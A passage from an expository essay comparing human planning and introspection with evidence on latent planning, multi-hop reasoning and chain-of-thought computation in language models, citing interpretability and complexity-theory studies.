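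Researchers who study planning make a similar distinction, between habit and planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the two-step task, which separates the two. A participant's first choice usually leads to one of two second choices but occasionally to the other, and the second choice may pay money. If a participant picks the left-hand symbol, reaches the second choice it rarely leads to, and wins money, habit and planning predict different next moves. Someone acting from habit will pick left again because left was followed by money, while someone who plans will pick right because it leads to that second choice more reliably. People's choices show a mixture of habit and planning.

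The main objection to dual-process theory is that the features it groups together need not occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that nobody had shown that fast processes are also the unconscious, unintentional and uncontrollable ones. A practised driver, for example, changes gear intentionally but with little effort. Results from the bat-and-ball puzzle also fit the theory poorly. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer it immediately, under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and then let them think again. Many of those who gave the correct final answer had already given it the first time.

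Defenders of the theory, notably Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, have replied that speed and the other features are only typical. They define the second kind of thinking by its reliance on working memory and its capacity to reason about hypothetical situations. This version is harder to refute, but its distinction is not the same as the one between planning and habit. Someone doing long multiplication works slowly and with effort but compares no outcomes, while the Intuitive Gamer compares outcomes quickly by looking at the next board.

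A single decision can also combine planning and habit. In what Kuperwajs and colleagues call the plan-until-habit scheme, a person searches a few steps ahead and then uses habitual values to judge the positions where the search stops, much as AlphaZero uses learned values. The evidence from the two-step task has also become less clear. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated habit learner could look like a planner on this task, and others that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could look like a habit learner. Describing thinking as "fast" or "slow" does not specify the procedure behind it.

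### Asking people how they decided

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general ideas about what usually causes a choice, so an onlooker could often give the same explanation.

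Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) ran an experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

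Both experiments have drawn good replies. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) pointed out that the shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair if it seemed no worse. On that reading, position affected the order of inspection but was never one of the shoppers' reasons, so it was reasonable for them to deny its influence. In the photograph experiment, people missed swaps partly because they failed to remember the faces. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated that experiment but, for some choices, had an interviewer help participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants who had this help detected 80% of the swaps. So people may have more access to their decisions than they show when briefly asked why they made them, although few use it unprompted.

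In work that began in 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew the most useful distinction, between explaining one's thinking afterwards and saying one's thoughts aloud while working. They agreed that people who explain themselves afterwards often have to guess. People who think aloud only have to voice what is already in mind, so talking shouldn't alter their thinking much beyond slowing it down. Their reports will be incomplete, because steps that have become automatic never come to mind in a form they could voice, but what they do report should be usable evidence. A 2011 analysis of 94 studies supported Ericsson and Simon, finding no sign that thinking aloud changes how well people perform. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better.

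Spoken thoughts can be incomplete. The narrations of De Groot's chess players didn't reveal what separated the strong players from the weak. But there is some evidence that spoken thoughts carry information that choices lack. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose formulas for how each of 72 people chose between gambles, using either their choices alone or their choices and what they had said. When the spoken thoughts were included, the best formula fitted held-back choices better for 59.7% of participants and was of a different type for 69.4%. Many participants who had seemed to compare the two options directly now seemed to work out an overall value for each one first. Some of these changes may be noise, because the search for formulas is partly random and Xie and colleagues don't report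 how often two searches of the same data would disagree.

### Five thousand attempts at 24

Until recently, think-aloud studies had few participants because turning recordings into data took so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated this step and ran what they believe is the largest such study so far. Participants played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24.

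A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation. Someone who starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 and says "three times four is twelve" moves to 1, 2 and 12. The graph also records the subgoals players set when they work backwards, for instance by noticing that 2 × 12 is 24 and trying to make 12. Claude's graphs agreed with those of two human coders somewhat less well than the humans agreed with each other, but coding all 4,947 attempts by hand would have taken about 816 hours.

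Different players tended to try the same short sequences of operations, far more than a program choosing random legal steps would. Yet they rarely worked backwards. Only 9% of attempts contained a subgoal, and 58% of players never set one. Attempts with exactly one subgoal succeeded 65% of the time, against 53% for attempts with none, although this difference shrank or disappeared when other language models were used to code the attempts. Attempts with several subgoals did no better than those with none, perhaps because people set more of them when they were stuck.

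Players had the most trouble with division. They solved 59% of the problems that could be done without it and 20% of those that required it. Of the players who failed at a problem that required division, 47% never tried it. This differs from searching too shallowly, because searching deeper doesn't help if the player never considers the right first step. Some players may have considered dividing without saying so.

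Thinking aloud made people slower. They took 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for players who worked in silence. They also solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for the silent group, though that gap could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups, which is some evidence that talking didn't change how people solved them. But Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant, even though the software kept prompting quiet players to speak.

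The graphs can't show that people solve these problems by search, because the coding assumes that they do. They show what the search looks like if there is one. One of the remarks that didn't fit the coding was "There has to be some multiplication here", which rules out many sequences without trying any of them.

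## Planning inside the network, before anything is written

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could still work on later words in advance. Attention lets each position use what the network computed at earlier ones, so a model could choose a word early and then write towards it, as someone composing a limerick may choose the last word of a line first.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen call this latent planning and set two conditions for it, both about the model's internal representation of a word or concept it has not yet written. The forward condition is that the representation causes the model to write that word at some point beyond the next token. The backward condition is that it also causes the model to write text that leads up to the word.

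The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets the first condition more easily than the second. A network may represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the representation doesn't shape the word in between, "is", because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

Decoding a future word with a probe meets neither condition. A model that just counts by twos needs only the current number to continue, yet a probe could predict from its activity at 4 that it will later write 10. Networks also carry information they don't use, as the verb tense experiment showed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires causal evidence. Some component of the network's activity must indicate the later word, and subtracting that component must affect whether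 the word appears.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best evidence that a language model meets both conditions comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers initially expected that the model had improvised, starting a line about hunger and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

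Researchers examined the network's activity in terms of features, which are components that ideally each stand for one concept. They find features by training a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of the first network's calculation using a large set of components, few of which are active at once. At the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The sound of "it" had activated features for rhymes, which had activated the features for the two words.

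The researchers then tested whether these features affected the line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word to "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. Tracing showed that the "rabbit" features had influenced those earlier words by promoting features for comparisons, which usually come before phrases such as "like a". In another test, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This changed the ending when they did it at the line break but had no effect at any other token.

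They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The meadow is there to give "green" something to describe, as the backward condition requires.

The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards a chosen word, but not how often it does so unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, their transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may have been improvising.

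### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A simpler test requires planning only one word ahead. A writer who completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to know the noun before choosing the article. Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest also always wrote "a" where "an" was correct. The next two did better as size increased, and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

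The smaller models could work out the later word but failed to use it when choosing the word before it. In a similar task, a model read that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and had to continue with either "is 1" or "are" and a larger number. Models below 14 billion weights could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". To test whether these features mattered, the researchers switched them off in sentences that each model had completed correctly. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an". They then multiplied the features' activity by five in sentences that the model had got wrong. The probability of a correct "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while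 "a" was again almost unaffected. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The difference between the two articles makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the coming noun only to produce "an".

This result has two possible explanations that don't involve planning. One is that the vector for "accountant" resembles the one for "an" and so directly raises the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun's features while holding all the others fixed, which left only the direct effect. That effect was much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. That remains possible for this sentence, but it is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the researchers found similar features.

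So the largest of these models does plan, but only one word past the next, and many people would find it generous to call that planning. The same models did little more planning when they had a whole line to fill. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It generally began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend back to the last word of the first line and copy its rhyming sound.

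The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the forward condition held. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the model's original line and the line it wrote after this change. They then had the model complete each line while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. If the model had been writing towards that rhyme, it should have produced it more often when completing the line written after the change.

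There were exceptions on a smaller scale. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model just before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fit the boosted feature, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often.

Pretraining may do little to encourage a model to plan further ahead. At every step, the model predicts what comes next from the actual text, not its own output. If it fails to predict "an" before a noun, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the noun is no harder to predict. Reinforcement learning usually works on text that the model wrote itself, where a bad early choice affects everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could therefore encourage more planning, though their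 experiments don't test this.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Two other studies seem to disagree about how common this planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported it in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights, and called it universal. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models with up to 70 billion weights and found that only Gemma-3-27B used rhyme information stored at the line break. Three model families appear in both studies, so differences between the models can't explain much of the disagreement.

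Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme by adding a vector to the network's activity at a single token. To push a line ending in "sick" towards a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activity over many first lines of each type and used the difference:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

In nearly all the models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as it normally rhymed with the old one. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when pushed towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

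Ma and Rui first used probes to predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break. These probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, whereas probes predicting ordinary text eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear", and copied the activity at one token from the second run into the first. If the model then ended the next line with "appear" instead of "night", the activity at that token carried the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the new rhyme when they copied the activity of all layers at once.

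| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62, mostly through five attention heads. In the other models, a probe can read the information at the line break, but that information has almost no effect on the rhyme.

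The two sets of measurements are compatible. Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position worked best in each model, usually the last word of the first line. When they tried the line break, they saw a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. When Ma and Rui repeated their comparison with added vectors instead of patching, they got the same result for the largest model in each family. The two groups disagree mostly about whether an effect at the last word counts as planning.

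If changing the activity at "fright" to resemble that at "fear" makes the model switch rhymes, that shouldn't count as evidence of planning on its own, because the change is a lot like changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvised the whole second line and looked back for the rhyme only at the end would also switch rhymes. An effect from changing the activity at the line break is somewhat better evidence, because the network has moved the information to a new place before writing the second line. But that information could still be just a copy of the rhyming sound, stored for later. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, had particular words active at the line break, and they changed how the line was built.

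The studies differ more seriously on the backward condition. Maar and colleagues took second lines that their models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model complete the line. In every model, the original rhyming sound came back more often than expected by chance. So the wording of the second lines did favour their rhymes, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found almost no such tendency in Qwen-3.

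Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which indicates the rhyme so strongly that a slight lean towards it in the second line could go unnoticed. They also used a rule for identifying rhyme features that, they say, missed a fair number. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight lean would show, including one that comes entirely from the last few words. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely without any plan for the whole line. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward, and these usually affected word choice only near the end of the line. Such short-range preparation fits the results of both studies.

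Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a feature for a new word at the line break strongly affected the start of the next line instead of its rhyme. With the word "around", one Gemma model began 703 of 720 lines with it and kept the old rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." This may be because Jacopin had to pick features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme. A feature that promotes a word immediately is poorly suited to making a model plan to use that word later.

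To get around this, Jacopin also copied all the activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, a method that requires no features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could be chance. Jacopin presents the results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it. Model size alone doesn't determine where it applies, since the smaller Gemma2 9B stores a usable rhyme at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

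### Two facts in one pass

Looking ahead also requires working out one fact from another, and a model that writes nothing down has to do this within its layers. Researchers study this with two-hop questions, where answering one question requires first answering another. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The Dallas question is another example. The swap from Texas to California showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the intermediate step to answer it.

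The order of the layers matters. If the network looks up Tesla's age in layer 20 but stores the list of elements in layer 10, it finds the age too late to use it in that pass. If the model writes "86", it can use the age in the next pass, which starts again from the first layer.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps, since it may have seen the first and last items together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in a lot of text. The researchers excluded questions like this, whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

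Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of facts, with each fact in a separate document. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. The test used the combined questions for another 243 pairs. The models knew the single facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

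The order in which the layers store facts can't be the whole explanation for the models' failures. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. The researchers also trained one model to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed.

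The same models could, however, combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. So the failure comes partly from how the models learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that the experiment could easily have led them to conclude that models can't do this at all.

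But putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights and gave them three birth years, in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987", followed by three sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to give Bob's birth year. None reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers got about half right, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The models had no training beyond pretraining on a trillion tokens, and Allen-Zhu thinks larger ones may well learn the skill.

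Larger models have become much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing anything first. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions that combined real facts in ways unlikely to occur in training text. The most common answer to each type of question made up less than 5% of the answers. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it indirectly and discarded answers that included any, but may have missed a few.

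Gemini's scores depended partly on 300 irrelevant numbers counted out after the question. Without them, it got 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions right. Each number gives the network another position at which to calculate. Much of the remaining difficulty is in recalling facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of the four-hop questions right.

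Greenblatt expects models to keep getting better at answering such questions without writing out the steps.

### Holding a target and comparing futures

Answering a two-hop question shows that a network can derive one result and use it to derive the next within a single forward pass, as a search would have to do for each move it looks ahead. It isn't planning, though, because the model has no alternatives to choose between. The rhyming examples are closer to planning, so the four tests can be applied to them.

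Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which partly meets the first test. But the outcome of choosing an ending is a finished line, and the researchers found only the two words, not two draft lines. There is also no evidence that the model judged how good each line would be, which is the second test. The word "carrot" may simply have made "rabbit" more active than "habit". The interventions show that the line depends on the target word, but they don't show that the choice of target depends on a comparison of outcomes, as the third test requires.

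In the "green" experiment, the experimenters set the target themselves, and the model adapted at once, without retraining. This resembles the fourth test, but to see whether the model plans, they would have to change what makes an ending good and let the model find a new target.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked more directly for alternatives to the path a model takes. They trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a network of links. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For problems the model solved, the researchers measured how much its internal activity, before it wrote anything, had in common with the correct path it didn't take. On short paths, with ordinary next-token training, this was 7.6 times the figure for the decoy, and on longer paths it was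 1.45 times.

That suggests the models represented both routes. It doesn't show that they compared them, because either route would work and the measurements are correlations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't disrupt one route to see whether the model switched to the other, a test Cruz did run on lines of play in the chess network.

A target word held in advance is more like a commitment, in Bratman's sense, than a search. Once "rabbit" was active, the word limited what Claude could sensibly write next, and Claude needed a phrase that would lead to it, whether or not it had first compared "rabbit" with other endings.

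## What writing out the steps adds

Language models that fail to combine two facts when they must answer immediately can often do it if they write the first fact down. Three explanations for this are plausible.

Writing out the steps may allow more sequential computation, because each new token takes another forward pass, which can use results already written down. The text may also serve as external memory, like the paper someone uses for long multiplication. Even if the steps compute nothing, they may make a correct answer more likely, because worked solutions in the training text mostly end in correct answers and a model that has started writing something similar may follow the same pattern.

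All three explanations could be true at once. But if steering were the whole explanation, a chain of thought would help only in the way a better-worded question does.

### Two experiments from 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples before each question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example gives the steps (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11) rather than the answer alone. Including the steps raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Much smaller models didn't benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Accuracy also hardly improved on problems that took only one step.

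The team also tested some simpler explanations for the improvement. When models wrote a row of dots before the answer, which adds forward passes but no content, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought. The same was true when the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, so seeing worked reasoning in the prompt wasn't enough. Writing only an equation before the answer helped with one-step and two-step problems but did little for GSM8K. Apparently the models needed to write some steps in words to turn those problems into equations.

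Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

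The added sentence contains no information about the problem, so it can only help by changing what the model writes next, which is also why its wording matters. On MultiArith, "First," (77.3%) did nearly as well as the original and "Let's think" (57.5%) did worse, while "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%) made little difference. The phrase steers the model in the sense that it determines whether the model writes out steps, but these results don't show what the steps do once written.

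### Examples with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote examples whose reasoning made no sense. One asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid reasoning is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid version, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45, and subtracting an unexplained 6 leaves 39.

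| Examples in the prompt | Correct on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Correct arithmetic on numbers that aren't in the question | 27.5 |
| Numbers and wording both unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

For a word problem about chocolates, worked examples with invalid reasoning about the right items helped more than examples with correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Invalid examples did almost as well there as valid ones, and better than examples that gave only answers.

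Only the examples contained invalid reasoning. When Wang and colleagues read what the model wrote for new questions, they found that nearly all its correct answers followed from sound steps. Their explanation is that the model had already learned this kind of reasoning in pretraining, and the examples mostly showed it what sort of text to produce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that examples work by steering the model. It leaves open whether the model's own steps do more than that, so it doesn't show that the logic of a chain of thought is unimportant.

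### Which problems benefit

Writing out steps helps language models mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. This suggests that the steps do more than steer the model, because the training text contains explanations of every kind, and steering alone should therefore help with most kinds of question.

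The team then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from writing out the steps came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

They also separated setting up a problem from solving it. A model first translated the problem into formal terms, such as equations, and then either answered directly, worked through the equations in writing or passed them to a solver program. Writing out the steps helped mostly with the solving, and the solver program did better still. One would expect this if the text supplies computation or memory, because equations have intermediate results to work out and store, while a question about where to find a toy car mostly doesn't.

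These were prompted models from 2024 or earlier. The comparison also can't separate computation from memory, since problems with many steps tend to need both.

### Keeping track of five objects

The difference is easier to see in a list of swaps, where five objects start in the order A B C D E and each instruction swaps the objects in two positions.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
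| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

If the model writes the order after every swap, each new order $s_t$ depends only on the previous one and the next swap $a_t$:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

This is a small job that stays the same size however long the list is, but the model still has to find its place in the list. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses the same task and includes a harder version in which a swap has a 90% chance of repeating the one before it, so neighbouring entries look alike.

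A model that answers at once has to use its layers to work out the final order from the list of swaps. It might need fewer layers than there are swaps, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which the network can compute without knowing where the objects are. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps, so 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

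Some problems have a shortcut. To know whether a coin is still heads up after a thousand people have either flipped it or left it alone, you only need to know whether the number of flips is odd, and the order doesn't matter. Order does matter for swaps. Doing the first two swaps in the table in the opposite order gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A. Order alone doesn't rule out a shortcut, since one exists for swaps of three or four objects, but as far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut for five.

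Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects which problems transformers can solve. For an input of length $n$, a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ adds very little. With a number of steps proportional to $n$, transformers can solve any problem that only requires reading the input item by item and keeping track of one of a fixed set of states. The swap problem is an example, and its states are the 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

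Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with the written text serving as the machine's tape. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has it imitate a circuit instead, writing the output of one logic gate per token. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves the more concrete result that a transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of equations by writing out the derivation.

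These constructions use the text for both memory and sequential computation, but I think the swap problem depends more on sequential computation. Attention can read the network's activity from every earlier position, so the network isn't short of storage as such. But as in the question about Tesla's age, it can't bring a result from a late layer back to an early one without writing it down. Memory probably matters more in long multiplication, where the network has to keep several partial products until the end.

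Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. The networks learned the task well with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing gives. To test whether the intermediate orders helped only by giving the network more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict those orders without being able to read them back as text. These networks didn't do well either, which suggests that the network has to be able to use what it has written.

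The theorems apply to lists of unlimited length, so they reveal less about any particular model. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, which might be enough for ten rounds of combining, and nothing here proves that it must fail on twenty swaps. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

### The unproved assumption

The claim that five objects allow no shortcut rests on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially, and some gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. In the circuits that define NC¹, gates take at most two inputs, but depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown that transformers that answer at once can solve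 only problems in TC⁰. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, so if TC⁰ contains it, the two classes are the same. The limit on a single forward pass therefore holds if the classes differ, which *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) calls a "common hardness assumption".

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and the assumption deserves a fresh look after two results on old conjectures in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had built many other hardness results, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains a November proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, so the assumption still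 stands. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview from August, notes that essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Even if the conjecture were false, a version of the limit would still hold. Li and colleagues considered transformers that round every number to a fixed precision after each operation, which is closer to how real hardware works. Without a chain of thought, these transformers fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. The five-object problem is provably outside AC⁰. But this model of a transformer is rather restrictive, since on a long enough input it can't even determine whether the number of heads in a series of coin flips is odd.

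### Dots instead of words

Filler tokens, such as the numbers that helped Gemini 3 Pro with multi-hop questions, give a model more computation without letting it write anything useful. They didn't help PaLM in 2022, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found problems where they work. In one, a model reads a list of numbers and decides whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A small transformer with four layers solved this every time if it could produce a row of dots first. Without the dots it did poorly, even with five times as many training steps.

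At one dot the network can add the first and second numbers, at another the first and third, and so on. None of these sums depends on another, so the network can compute them in parallel. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third number brings that dot's sum to zero. At the end, it only has to check whether any dot had such a number.

Dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written number can. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with filler tokens stay inside TC⁰, so if the conjecture is right, no reasonable number of dots will let a model work through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

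The small transformers also had to be trained on chains of thought whose steps could run in parallel before they could use the dots. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't work. This may be why commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't perform better with filler.

Some large language models now answer more accurately when given filler text. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems with no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a list of counting numbers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains in two open models: DeepSeek V3 went from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about the position of a letter, and Kimi K2 went from 27.3% to 35.6% on adding two recalled facts. The filler had to come between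 the question and the answer. That would make sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the problem, because positions before the question can't use information from it.

So the extra positions help by themselves, and as far as is known, models now use them without having been trained to. But these gains are under ten points, whereas written steps more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. Although the tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, most of the benefit of a chain of thought seems to depend on its having content.

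### Stacking blocks

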